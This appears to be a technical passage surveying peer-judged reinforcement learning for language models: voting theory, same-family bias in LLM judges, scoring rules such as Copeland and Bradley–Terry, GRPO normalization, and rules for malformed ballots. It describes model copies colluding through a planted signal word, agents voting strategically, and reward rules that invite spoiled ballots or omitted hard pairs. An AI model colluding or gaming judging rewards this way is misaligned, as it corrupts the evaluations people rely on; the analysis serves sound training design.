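Holzman and Moulin (2013), in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize*, require each agent to nominate exactly one other agent, so B could not withdraw its support as it did above. They construct impartial rules that spread influence evenly among the agents. They also prove that no impartial rule can guarantee both that an agent nominated by all the others wins and that the winner has at least one nomination.

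With three agents, the first guarantee is already impossible. Suppose A nominates B, B nominates C and C nominates A. If A had nominated C instead, C would have had both possible nominations and won, so A would have lost. A's nomination cannot affect whether A wins, so A must also lose in the original case. The same argument rules out B and C, so no one can win the prize.

In peer-judged training, these limits matter when the program rewards only the top entry. In the running example, B could vote against A instead of for it in A's comparisons with C and D. That would cut A's wins from five to three and leave B in the lead with four, but B's win rate would still be 4 out of 6. If each agent's reward is its win rate, the impossibility results for single winners don't apply, because the program never chooses a winner.

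### Bias towards relatives and copies

An agent that cannot gain from a vote may still be biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) looked for bias in a panel of judges from four open model families. The judges made 9,312 pairwise judgements, seeing each pair in both orders, and no judge evaluated its own output.

Awuni and colleagues compared the support that the same family received from different judges. They did not compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, because they found that this simpler test mostly measures which family writes the best answers. Support below is the share of comparisons won, with each tie or pair of conflicting verdicts counted as half a win.

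| Family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift, in points | Average support its judge gave other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 48.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 46.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 48.6% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 50.1% |

The simple test compares the first and last columns of figures. It makes the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge fair, yet each gave its own family 7.6 points more support than the other judges did. This lift averaged 6.7 points. (Rounding explains the small mismatch in Llama's row.) On a subset with human verdicts, accounting for them hardly changed the estimated family effect, although the two human judges agreed on only about two thirds of the pairs.

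Familiarity may explain part of the bias. On average, judges assigned roughly twice the probability to the tokens of same-family answers as to those of other answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues treat this result as a correlation, so it doesn't establish that judges prefer an answer because they find it predictable.

Other studies find such bias in some families but not all. In *Play Favorites*, GPT and Claude judges favoured their relatives, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which covers judges that work with images as well as text, 9 of 12 pairings of a Qwen-based judge with a different Qwen-based author showed a positive bias. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) reports a small effect on measurements of personality traits in models' answers. Replacing a Gemini judge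 with a Claude judge lowered the trait scores of Gemini models by 0.025 and raised those of Claude models by 0.016, relative to GPT models, which are related to neither judge.

The effect on rewards depends on which agents in the group are related. Suppose that A and B are related, C and D have no relatives, and a related judge adds 6.7 percentage points to an entry's chance of beating an unrelated one. B judges two of A's six comparisons, both against unrelated rivals, so A's win rate rises by about 2.2 points. B gains the same amount, and C and D each lose that much. If A, B and C are all related, every judge of D's entry is a relative of its opponent, and D's win rate falls by the full 6.7 points. Among entries of similar quality, a shift of this size can determine which agents receive a positive advantage.

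Jiang and colleagues' pool avoids this particular imbalance because all ten models are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on different data, so each judge is about equally related to both contestants. When all agents share one policy, each judge is exactly equally related to both, so relatedness can't bias any judge toward either entry.

Excluding the author's vote doesn't correct any bias that the judges share. If they all favour text that is predictable to them, they will tend to vote for whichever entry is more typical of the model, regardless of which copy wrote it.

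Copies can also use a signal to favour one another. Chang and colleagues instructed copies of GPT-4.1 mini to include the word "plebeian" in their answers and to prefer answers that contained it. They added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary personas. The copies' scores rose rapidly as more were added, even though the judges never saw authors' names and the copies did not always follow the instruction. An exclusion rule would stop a single copy from gaining this way, because it can gain only by voting for itself, but two or more could still vote for each other's entries.

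## Turning votes into a reward for each agent

The training program converts the pairwise votes into a single number for each entry. The simplest way is to count the entry's wins. Other rules exist because votes can be lopsided, circular or unevenly spread over the entries. In the example with A, B, C and D, all these rules produce the same order.

### Four scores from the same twelve votes

Each pair in the example has two judges.

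| Pair | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1–1 | Tied |
| A and C | 2–0 | A wins |
| A and D | 2–0 | A wins |
| B and C | 1–1 | Tied |
| B and D | 2–0 | B wins |
| C and D | 1–1 | Tied |

The win rate is

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

where a tie is a vote that calls the two entries equal. A program can also use (wins − losses) / comparisons. This is always twice the win rate minus 1, so it holds the same information on a scale from −1 to +1, with zero for an entry that wins as often as it loses.

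The Copeland score first decides each pair by majority vote. An entry then gets one point for each rival it beats and half a point for each tie. A beat C and D and tied with B, so it has 2.5 points. A stricter version gives nothing for a tie, so C and D would both have zero.

The Bradley–Terry score comes from a statistical model of the votes. The model gives each entry a strength θ and assumes that

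probability that i beats j = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Two equally strong entries each win half the votes. An entry that leads by 1 in strength wins 73% of votes, and one that leads by 2 wins 88%.

| Entry | Win rate | Wins minus losses | Copeland score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.83 | +0.67 | 2.5 | 1.38 |
| B | 0.67 | +0.33 | 2 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 | −0.66 |
| D | 0.17 | −0.67 | 0.5 | −1.38 |

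The program searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It can start with every strength at zero, which gives each entry three expected wins in its six comparisons. A won five and D won one, so the program raises A's strength and lowers D's. It repeats this adjustment until every entry's expected number of wins equals its actual number. At the final strengths, A has a 67% chance against B, 88% against C and 94% against D, which makes five expected wins with two votes on each pair. Only differences between strengths affect the probabilities, so the program also has to fix the overall level, usually by setting the average to zero.

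If every pair is compared the same number of times, an entry with a higher Bradley–Terry score always has more expected wins. Since expected wins match actual wins, the scores rank the entries exactly as win rates do. Only the spacing between entries differs, and in the example the difference is small.

### Perfect records and ties

Suppose D had voted for A over B instead of the other way round. A would then have won all six of its votes. Under the model, any finite strength leaves A some chance of losing, so its expected wins stay below six and a higher strength always fits the votes better. The search therefore never ends, and A's strength grows without limit. An entry that loses every vote causes the same problem in the other direction. The search also never ends if some group of entries never loses a vote to the rest.

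In small groups, an entry often wins every vote. If the best of four entries has an 80% chance of winning each of its six votes, and the votes are independent, it wins all six on about 26% of tasks.

The usual solution is to penalize extreme strengths or, to similar effect, add some imaginary votes. With one imaginary tie added to every pair, the strengths after D's change of vote are about 1.23 for A, −0.03 for B, −0.40 for C and −0.80 for D. But the size of A's lead depends on how many imaginary votes the designer adds, and fewer would put A further ahead on the same ballots. Win rates and Copeland scores don't require this choice, because a perfect record gets the maximum score.

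The basic model also doesn't allow ties, since one of the two entries has to win. Programs commonly count a tie as half a win for each entry. A pair that both judges call equal is then counted the same way as a pair for which they pick opposite winners.

*MARS-RA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Bradley–Terry scores to divide the credit for a joint task. Two to four simulated robots have to get through a doorway without colliding, herd sheep or collect balls. The tasks rarely give a reward, and the reward doesn't show which robot helped. An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the camera views of two robots and picks the robot that contributed more, judging each pair in both orders. The program fits the robots' strengths, then divides each robot's e^θ by the sum for all robots to get shares of credit that add up to 1. (For A, B, C and D, the shares would be 0.60, 0.29, 0.08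 and 0.04.) A robot earns a bonus when its share rises from one step to the next and loses reward when its share falls.

After training, the robots succeeded in 52%, 68% and 46% of attempts at the three tasks. When the outside model gave scores from 0 to 1 instead of comparing, training was less stable and the results were worse overall. Perfect records arise easily in the doorway task because it has only two robots. If the judge prefers the same one in both orders, the fit has no finite solution. Wang and colleagues' formula for the fit includes no penalty to prevent this, although their proof of its accuracy relies on a penalized version.

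### Majorities and margins

Copeland scores and win rates agree in the four-agent example because every pair has exactly two votes. A pair ends 2–0, 1–1 or 0–2, and the first entry gets 1, ½ or 0 Copeland points, which is always half the votes it received. Each entry's Copeland score is therefore half its total votes. The two measures can differ if judges are allowed to call ties. If one judge prefers A and the other calls a tie, A gets 1.5 of the 2 votes but a full Copeland point.

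With five agents, every pair has three judges, and the two rules can disagree about who comes first. Suppose that the agents rank one another's entries as follows, best first:

- A ranks B, C, D, E.
- B ranks E, A, C, D.
- C ranks A, B, D, E.
- D ranks A, B, C, E.
- E ranks B, C, D, A.

| Entry | Wins out of 12 | Win rate | Copeland score | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.66 |
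| B | 10 | 0.83 | 3 | 1.42 |
| C | 6 | 0.50 | 2 | −0.01 |
| D | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | −1.03 |
| E | 3 | 0.25 | 0 | −1.03 |

A beats every rival, but only by 2–1. B loses to A by 2–1 and beats each of the others 3–0. Copeland scores put A first because it won all its pairings, while the other two rules put B first because it received more votes.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) describes the same conflict in learning from human preferences. Two people rank three colours in the order red, green, blue, while three other people rank them blue, red, green. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives each colour a point for every colour that a voter ranks below it. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though three of the five people like blue best. Training with the Bradley–Terry model effectively follows the Borda count.

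Which result is preferable depends on why the judges disagree. If they are all trying to measure the same quality but make random mistakes, a 3–0 result is better evidence than a 2–1 result, and a rule that ignores the margin discards useful information. If one judge has unusual taste, Copeland scores limit that judge's influence. For example, E ranked A last, so A lost three votes but no Copeland points. But Copeland scores can depend heavily on a single vote in a close pair. If C alone had preferred B to A, B would have had 4 points and A 3, while each win rate would have moved by only one twelfth.

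### Cycles

D's ballot in the four-agent example was circular, but a group can produce a cycle even when every ballot is consistent. Suppose one judge ranks three entries X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by 2–1. All four rules give X, Y and Z equal scores, which is sensible, but you can't tell from those scores whether the votes formed a cycle or the judges couldn't tell the entries apart.

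When a cycle involves only some of a group's entries, it usually doesn't show in the scores. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) point out that a ranking can't contain a cycle, so any method that produces a ranking discards circular preferences. They tested how well different methods kept the non-circular ones, using triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. Their larger data set came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. On that set, Bradley–Terry scores kept the order in 77% of the triples, while Elo, a chess rating that changes after each match, kept it in 68%. On a smaller set of votes, the figures were 57% and 53%.

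If judges voted by coin toss, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three comparisons are circular. Wang and colleagues found cycles in 9% of triples in the robot tasks, so their outside judge was far from random, but its votes still left some sets of robots without a consistent order.

### Uneven numbers of comparisons

Win rates correct for unequal numbers of comparisons but not for the strength of opponents. Suppose the program collects four votes on each of three pairs, and P beats Q, Q beats R, and S beats R, each by 3–1. P and S then have the same win rate, 75%, even though P beat a stronger opponent.

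| Entry | Wins | Comparisons | Win rate | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Q | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| R | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | −1.10 |

Raw counts put Q first because it had twice as many chances to win as P. Win rates put P and S level, although S faced only the weakest entry. Bradley–Terry scores put S level with Q, since both beat R by the same margin, and put P above them. This adjustment for the strength of opponents is the main reason to prefer Bradley–Terry scores when not every pair is compared, as in a tournament. The scores need a chain of comparisons that connects all the entries, so S could not be ranked from the votes if the program had never compared it with another entry.

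In the data from Daynauth and colleagues, ranking models by win rate came closer to the Bradley–Terry ranking when the schedule was more even. In their smaller set, 11 models each had between 501 and 529 matches, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.98. In the Chatbot Arena data, where the number of matches per model ranged from 954 to 30,416, the correlation was 0.91.

Bradley–Terry scores performed worse on the uneven schedule than theory suggests. Daynauth and colleagues used each method to predict held-back votes and measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. On the even schedule, every method scored 0.87 or 0.88. On the uneven one, Elo scored 0.90 and Bradley–Terry only 0.82. They attribute part of the gap to the fit overestimating the strength of models with lopsided records, such as GPT-4 Turbo, which had 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. A milder form of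 the problem caused by perfect records may therefore persist even with thousands of votes.

### Two conditions from voting theory

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) examines whether scoring rules meet two conditions. Unanimity requires x to score higher than y if every voter prefers x to y. If the majority verdicts on all pairs fit a single order, majority consistency requires the scores to follow that order.

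Win rates and Bradley–Terry scores violate majority consistency in the five-agent example. The majorities fit the order A, B, C, D, E, but both methods put B first. Copeland scores always satisfy majority consistency, because when such an order exists, the first agent beats all its rivals, the second beats all but one, and so on.

The main result of Ge and colleagues is about reward models, which calculate a score from an answer's features and can therefore score answers that nobody has compared. They assume that the score is a weighted sum of the features and that each voter's ranking also comes from some weighted sum. Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry fitting and fitting with a wide range of similar formulas can violate both conditions, even when every voter has ranked every answer.

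Their counterexample has three answers, a, b and c, each with a near-copy. Most voters rank a's pair above b's and b's above c's, and the rest rank the pairs in the opposite order, but everyone agrees that c's copy is slightly better than c. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that best fit the large, disputed differences put c above its copy. Because c and its copy have almost the same features, their scores are almost equal and the mistake barely affects the fit.

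*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models, including those whose score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network. The paper also notes that any finite Bradley–Terry fit respects unanimity when the program can set every score freely and has votes on all pairs. A program that fits separate strengths for the entries on each task meets these conditions, but one that trains a reward model on peer votes from many tasks does not.

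Ge and colleagues also construct a rule that meets both conditions for weighted sums. It considers only orders that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. It gives first place to the answer with the highest Copeland score that any of these orders puts first, then fills each remaining place in the same way. Ranking by Copeland score alone would not work, because there may be no weights that produce that order. They also prove that every rule based only on majority verdicts can violate unanimity in this setting.

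All these guarantees assume that the same voters judge every pair. Peer voting breaks the assumption, because each agent sits out the pairs that contain its own entry. As a result, even Copeland scores can violate a unanimous preference. Take five agents with these rankings:

- A ranks B, C, D, E.
- B ranks C, D, E, A.
- C ranks E, A, B, D.
- D ranks C, A, B, E.
- E ranks D, A, B, C.

C, D and E, the three agents that may compare A with B, all prefer A. Yet B has a Copeland score of 3 and A has a score of only 1. B beats C, D and E by 2–1 each with the help of A's vote, and those three each beat A by 2–1 with the help of B's vote.

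Win rates do better here, since A and B tie at 0.5. If all the ballots are complete and consistent rankings, win rates cannot reverse a unanimous preference under the exclusion rule. Each of the N−2 eligible judges gives the preferred entry at least one more win than the other, and the two authors' ballots can at most cancel that lead. The same is true of Bradley–Terry scores, because they rank entries in the same order as win rates when every pair has the same number of votes.

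### From scores to advantages

GRPO turns the scores into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by the standard deviation. With complete ballots, the mean is constant under every rule. It is 0.5 for win rates, (N−1)/2 for Copeland scores, and 0 for both wins minus losses and Bradley–Terry scores.

The division removes differences in scale. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that outputs the strength of preference for one answer over another, averages this number over each answer's rivals, and normalizes the averages in the same way.

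 With the standard deviation calculated as in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025), which averages the squared differences over the whole group, the example gives these advantages:

| Rule | A | B | C | D | A's advantage without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | +0.33 |
| Wins minus losses | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | +0.67 |
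| Copeland score | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 | +1.00 |
| Bradley–Terry score | +1.28 | +0.61 | −0.61 | −1.28 | +1.38 |

After the division, the choice of rule barely changes the update for this group. Without the division, Bradley–Terry scores would produce updates about four times as large as win rates would, so the designer would have to adjust the size of the training steps to match.

Dividing by the standard deviation exaggerates small differences when the entries are nearly tied. Suppose the four agents call every pair equal, except that C casts one vote for A over B. A's win rate is then 0.58, B's is 0.42, and C and D stay at 0.5. The standard deviation is only 0.06, so A's advantage is +1.41 and B's is −1.41. A gets a larger advantage from this one vote out of twelve than it got for winning five comparisons out of six.

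*Pref-GRPO* (2025) calls this effect "illusory advantage" and proposes pairwise preferences as the remedy for image generators trained on marks. Votes spread the scores out more, but the spread may be due to chance. If four entries are equally good and the judges pick winners at random, the win rates typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.20. The standard deviation in the running example was 0.26, not much larger. With eight agents, each entry has 42 comparisons instead of 6, and chance alone produces a spread of only about 0.08. But dividing by the standard deviation scales this smaller spread up to the same size, so a larger group helps only if real differences between the entries outweigh the noise.

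*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation removes everything except the sign of the difference. An entry that wins 51 votes out of 100 gets the same advantage as one that wins all 100. In larger groups, the effect is harder to predict. In one of the paper's tests, which rewarded variety among the answers, the division shifted the balance that training reached between two answers by up to 0.19, so the paper leaves the division out. Doing the same with win rates would give A an advantage of 0.08 in the near-tie, a quarter of its 0.33 in the original example. It would also keep win rates impartial. A compromise is to add a larger constant to the standard deviation. With a constant of 0.1, A's advantage is 0.52 in the near-tie and 0.92 in the original example.

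Scores are relative under all of these rules, as they are with win rates, so a group's rewards don't change if all its agents improve equally. A flat reward curve therefore doesn't mean that learning has stopped. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that GRPO's normalization ignores the absolute level of any reward, including marks from an outside judge, but with marks the designer can still check whether the average before normalization is rising. To track progress with peer votes, the designer can include an old entry in some of the comparisons and record how often new entries beat it.

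### SERL: one model as author and judge

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested the whole path from pairwise votes to an update with a single model, Qwen3-8B. The model writes four answers to each prompt and compares all six pairs. It judges each pair four times, twice in each order, which makes 24 votes. Each vote is a fresh sample from the model and isn't tied to any particular answer, so there is no author's vote to exclude. The repeated votes show how consistent one model's judgement is, not how far independent judges agree.

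The reward that Ou and colleagues give answers is a win rate. They call it "Copeland-style", but their formula counts individual winning votes rather than deciding each pair by majority. It divides by all 24 votes, although each answer takes part in only 12, so an answer that wins every vote scores 0.5. Normalization makes this harmless. Their illustration divides by the number of rivals instead. In it, the first answer beats the second and third, the second beats the third and fourth, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first. The four answers score 2/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3. The rule produces a usable order despite the cycles in the votes, but only by ranking the fourth answer below the first, which it beat.

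A win counts only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and the program multiplies each counted win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. A winner that is 10% longer than its rival earns 0.91 of a win. As written, the formula still divides by all 24 votes, so an answer much longer or shorter than the other three scores zero however good it is, which discourages unusual lengths.

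The model also earns a reward for judging. A vote gets +1 if the answer it favours has the higher overall score, −1 if it has the lower score, and 0 if the scores are equal. In the four-agent example, this rule would give +1 to nine of the twelve votes and −1 to three, namely B's vote for D over C and D's votes for B over A and C over B. After normalization, the nine votes would have an advantage of +0.58 and the other three −1.73. SERL trains the same weights on the text of the answers and judgements together. During training, the average judging reward rose from 0.45 to 0.6, a level that Ou and colleagues interpret as 80% of votes agreeing with the overall ranking. This agreement doesn't show that the votes are accurate, because the votes themselves determine the ranking.

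The training prompts asked for news summaries, short stories or answers to general questions, and each task had its own training run. Ou and colleagues compared SERL with five other methods, all starting from Qwen3-8B:

- Online-DPO has the model pick the better of two of its own answers and learn from the choice.
- Self-Rewarding has the model score its answers one at a time.
- Meta-Rewarding also trains the model's judging.
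- RLSC rewards answers in which the model is confident.
- GRPO with ROUGE-L rewards overlap with a human-written summary.

GPT-4o compared each pair of summaries or stories in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as ties. The general questions came from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 as a judge and corrects for response length.

| Method | SERL's win rate against it, summaries | SERL's win rate against it, stories | Its own score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
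|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 62.8% | 61.5% | 52.4% |
| Online-DPO | 55.2% | 50.5% | 54.1% |
| Self-Rewarding | 59.5% | 55.2% | 51.3% |
| Meta-Rewarding | 59.2% | 56.7% | 54.7% |
| RLSC | 86.2% | – | 52.1% |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 99.2% | – | – |
| SERL | – | – | 59.9% |

SERL improved clearly on the untrained model and came close to Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, which scored 62.2% on AlpacaEval. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B gained less, rising from 31.6% to 34.4%. The comparison with Online-DPO is the most informative, because that method also learns from the model's own pairwise choices but uses only two answers. On stories, the two methods were nearly level, with 31 wins for SERL, 28 losses and 241 ties. SERL's 99.2% against ROUGE-L mostly reflects how poor ROUGE-L is as a reward, since training on it led to summaries about a fifth as long as SERL's. Ou and colleagues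 also removed the usual initial fine-tuning from Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding, so that no method had outside training data. All the evaluators were language models, and SERL's stories were 21% longer than the untrained model's, so length may account for some of its wins there.

Ou and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time and compared each reduced version with the full one.

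| Version | Win rate against full SERL, summaries | Win rate against full SERL, stories | Score on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for judging | 45.3% | 44.7% | 54.5% |
| No reward for answers | 32.3% | 39.8% | 51.5% |
| No reversal of order | 42.5% | 48.7% | 54.0% |

Without the reward for judging, SERL scored about the same on AlpacaEval as Online-DPO, so counting votes over four answers instead of two does not by itself explain SERL's lead on that benchmark. Training only the judging left the model slightly below its starting score. Without the length rule, the average summary soon grew beyond 1,000 tokens, while the full method kept it at around 600. When the judge no longer saw each pair in both orders, it began to favor whichever answer came second. On summaries, this change hurt performance more than removing the reward for judging did.

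## Unreadable, missing and contradictory votes

The scoring rules so far assume that every judge returns a complete set of clear votes, which language models don't always do. In CoNL, Sui and Hooi ask each agent to write one comparison per line, such as "Agent 0 > Agent 1", with "=" for entries of equal quality. The training program has to find these lines in the reply and turn them into votes. It also needs a rule for lines it can't use, and some rules reward agents for submitting unusable ballots.

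Ties need a rule too, even though "=" is a permitted vote. Sui and Hooi fit Bradley–Terry scores with a formula in which every comparison has a winner and a loser, and they reward a judge according to how often it picks the same entry as the majority. They state no rule for ties in either calculation, and none for malformed lines. A tie can never match the majority's pick, so if the program keeps ties in the count, an honest tie lowers the judge's reward as much as a vote against the majority.

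### Faults in a ballot

| Fault | Mild rule | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict in the required format | Count a tie | Drop the vote, or the ballot if no vote is readable |
| A vote on an agent that doesn't exist | Drop the vote | Drop the ballot |
| A forbidden self-comparison | Drop the vote | Drop the ballot |
| The same pair twice in one ballot | Count matching votes once and opposite votes as a tie | Drop every vote on the pair |
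| Opposite verdicts when the program swaps the order | Count a tie | Drop both votes |
| A reply that breaks off early | Keep the complete votes | Drop the ballot |

For any of these faults, the program can also ask the judge again or penalize it.

A vote on a nonexistent agent can mean that the judge has misnumbered all the agents. CoNL numbers its agents from 0, so the last agent in a group of four is Agent 3. If a judge counts from 1 and votes on "Agent 4", its other votes probably refer to the wrong entries too, even though they look valid. It is then safer to drop the whole ballot. A self-comparison doesn't cast the same doubt on the other votes, so dropping it alone is usually enough.

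Repeated votes distort the win rates if the program counts every line. If C wrote A>B three times in the four-agent example, A's win rate would rise from 5/6 to 7/8 and B's would fall from 4/6 to 4/8. Sui and Hooi define a ballot as a set of comparisons, so an exact repeat should count once. But A>B and B>A are different comparisons, so a judge that writes both casts two votes that cancel out.

Replies often break off because the judge runs out of tokens, for instance after reasoning about long entries. If every judge takes the pairs in the same order, the last pairs lose the most votes. Varying the order between judges spreads the lost votes more evenly across the pairs.

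A tighter format prevents several of these faults. If the program lists the permitted pairs and the judge answers "first", "second" or "tie" for each, the judge doesn't have to name agents or choose pairs. A program can also read a verdict without parsing free text. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model that controls robots and use another model to grade its reasoning from A to D. After the grader has written its explanation, the program compares the probabilities of the four grade tokens at a fixed place in the text. The same method could read votes, although a reply that broke off before the verdict would still need a rule.

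### One unreadable ballot out of four

Suppose C's whole ballot is unreadable, so the program loses the votes A>B, A>D and B>D. As with any missing ballot, the author's own entry (here C's) keeps all six of its comparisons, and the other three entries keep four each. The last column below shows C's advantage under GRPO.

| Treatment of C's ballot | A | B | C | D | Group mean | C minus the mean | C's advantage |
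|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable, as before | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −0.63 |
| Dropped, with wins divided by the votes that remain | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.52 | −0.19 | −0.81 |
| Dropped, with wins still divided by 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.30 |
| Counted as three ties | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | −0.17 | −1.00 |

Keeping the denominator at 6 is the worst of these rules. It treats every missing vote as a loss for both entries, which lowers the scores of C's rivals but not C's own. C ends up almost level with the group mean because its ballot failed. In a group of N, any agent whose ballot fails lowers the mean by 1/(2N), or 0.125 for four agents, and gains that much relative to the mean, however many other ballots fail. If every ballot fails, all scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

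Dividing by the remaining votes is much better but still not quite neutral. C's lost ballot is the only one with no comparisons involving C's entry, so without it, a larger share of each rival's votes comes from comparisons with C. Because C's entry is weak, this helps the rivals. In a group of four, losing a ballot multiplies the distance between its author's score and the group mean by 9/8, which hurts weak authors and helps strong ones. In a group of eight, the factor is only 49/48.

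Counting ties keeps C exactly 0.17 below the mean. But the standard deviation falls from 0.26 to 0.17, so dividing by it enlarges C's disadvantage. A strong author benefits from the same effect. If A's ballot had been the unreadable one, A's advantage would have risen from 1.26 to 1.63.

These effects can teach agents to spoil their ballots if the reward for an agent's entry also trains the text of its ballot. One solution is to subtract a fixed 0.5, the mean for complete ballots, and leave out the division. Under the second or fourth rule in the table, C's advantage is then −0.17 whether or not its ballot is readable. Training the ballots on a separate reward also removes this incentive, but the lost votes still affect how the entries are trained. C was the only judge that preferred A to B, so A and B have the same win rate without its ballot.

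Li and colleagues handle lost ballots more simply in their robot system. Several outside judges each rank all eight attempts at a task. The program discards any invalid ballot entirely and rescales the remaining judges' weights to add up to 1. This treats all the attempts equally, because each ballot covers all of them. In peer voting, each ballot leaves out the voter's own entry, so the program has to rescale each entry's score separately.

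An entry may also end up with no votes, which makes its win rate 0/0. In Li and colleagues' system, if no valid ballot remains, the reward uses only its other components. Under peer voting there may be no other components, in which case the program could leave the entry out of the update or give it a win rate of 0.5. Either choice benefits a weak author. For example, D's advantage was −1.26 in the original example, so D would gain from an entry that made every judge's reply fail.

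### Asking again, penalties and honest abstention

Asking the judge again recovers votes but takes extra calls. If one reply in ten fails at random, a second attempt leaves about 1% of votes unreadable. But a reply that broke off because the entries were long will probably break off again, so the program needs a limit on attempts and a rule for votes that are still unreadable. If the program trains only on the successful replies, the judge gets no training signal to avoid the failures and may keep needing the extra calls.

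A penalty supplies that signal. Thinking Machines' *env and envgroupbuilder*, a documentation page for the company's training service, Tinker, gives this reward for tasks with a known answer:

reward = format coefficient × (correct format − 1) + correct answer

"Correct format" and "correct answer" are each 1 or 0. With a coefficient of 0.1, for example, a correct answer earns 1 in the right format and 0.9 in the wrong one, while a wrong answer earns 0 or −0.1 respectively. Correctness therefore affects the reward far more than format does.

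Votes have no known answer to put in the second term. If the penalty is a ballot's only reward, it teaches the judge to write readable votes, but a judge that always votes "first" avoids the penalty as well as a careful one does. The penalty should apply only to the text of the ballot. If the program subtracts it from the reward for the agent's entry, a good entry becomes less likely because its author made a formatting mistake as a judge. CoNL can apply the penalty this way because it gives different rewards to different parts of an agent's text. It gives the first ballot no reward, so only the final ballot, which uses the same line format, could teach the judge to write readable votes.

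Penalties can also discourage judges from abstaining honestly. Suppose that a judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct vote and 0 for a wrong one, by whatever standard the program uses. A judge with 55% confidence in its pick has an expected reward of 0.55 from voting. If the program treats "cannot tell" as malformed and gives it a reward of −0.1, the judge learns to guess, even when it cannot tell which entry is better. In the four-agent example, a random guess raises one entry's win rate by 1/12 and lowers the other's by the same amount, compared with a tie. If the reward for abstaining is 0.6 instead, the judge abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%. Higher rewards for abstaining would leave few votes to train on.

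Giving the judge separate answers for "equally good" and "cannot tell" helps because a tie is evidence that two entries are close, while a vote from a judge that can't follow either entry is not. The program can drop a "cannot tell" vote without a penalty.

Rewards for failed replies also need checking against the rewards for readable ones. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model to judge by writing out a discussion among several evaluators. One part of its reward gives 0.2 if the verdicts in the discussion are unreadable, but nothing if the evaluators agree on a wrong verdict without discussion. An unreadable discussion can therefore score higher than a readable mistake, but the model has no reason to aim for unreadable verdicts, since a readable discussion scores at least 0.3.

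Li and colleagues' robot system has a smaller gap of the same kind. If the program can't get a grade for an attempt's reasoning, it sets the main part of the reward to 0.1. An attempt that gets the lowest grade, comes last in the judges' ranking and scores zero for its list of planned tasks receives only 0.09.

### Ballots that leave out the hard pairs

A judge can also return a readable ballot with some pairs missing. CoNL's prompt asks for pairwise comparisons but doesn't require the agent to cover every pair, and the reward for judging is the share of the agent's votes that match the majority. A judge that votes on six pairs and matches the majority on five earns 0.83. If it had listed only the easiest pair, it would probably have earned 1. Training on this reward can therefore lead judges to leave out the close pairs, where additional votes are most useful. An empty ballot gives 0/0,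 for which Sui and Hooi state no rule.

Qian and colleagues report "parsed accuracy" for the judges they compare, which suggests that they count only readable verdicts. If a judge gets 60 of 100 pairs right and 20 wrong and returns 20 unreadable replies, its accuracy is 75% on the readable verdicts but only 60% on all the pairs. The 75% figure helps show how far to trust a vote that the program can read. But this measure can make a judge look better when its unreadable replies fall on hard pairs, so the failure rate should be reported with it.

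Li and colleagues stopped their robot model from gaining reward by leaving out its list of planned tasks. The model often has to output this list, which counts for 30% of the reward. If the list is missing, the scoring program calculates the reward from the other two components alone. If both of those are 0.8, a missing list would give a reward of 0.8, while a list that scored zero would give 0.56. The program therefore also multiplies the reward for an attempt with no list by at most 0.7, which brings it down to 0.56 or less in this example.

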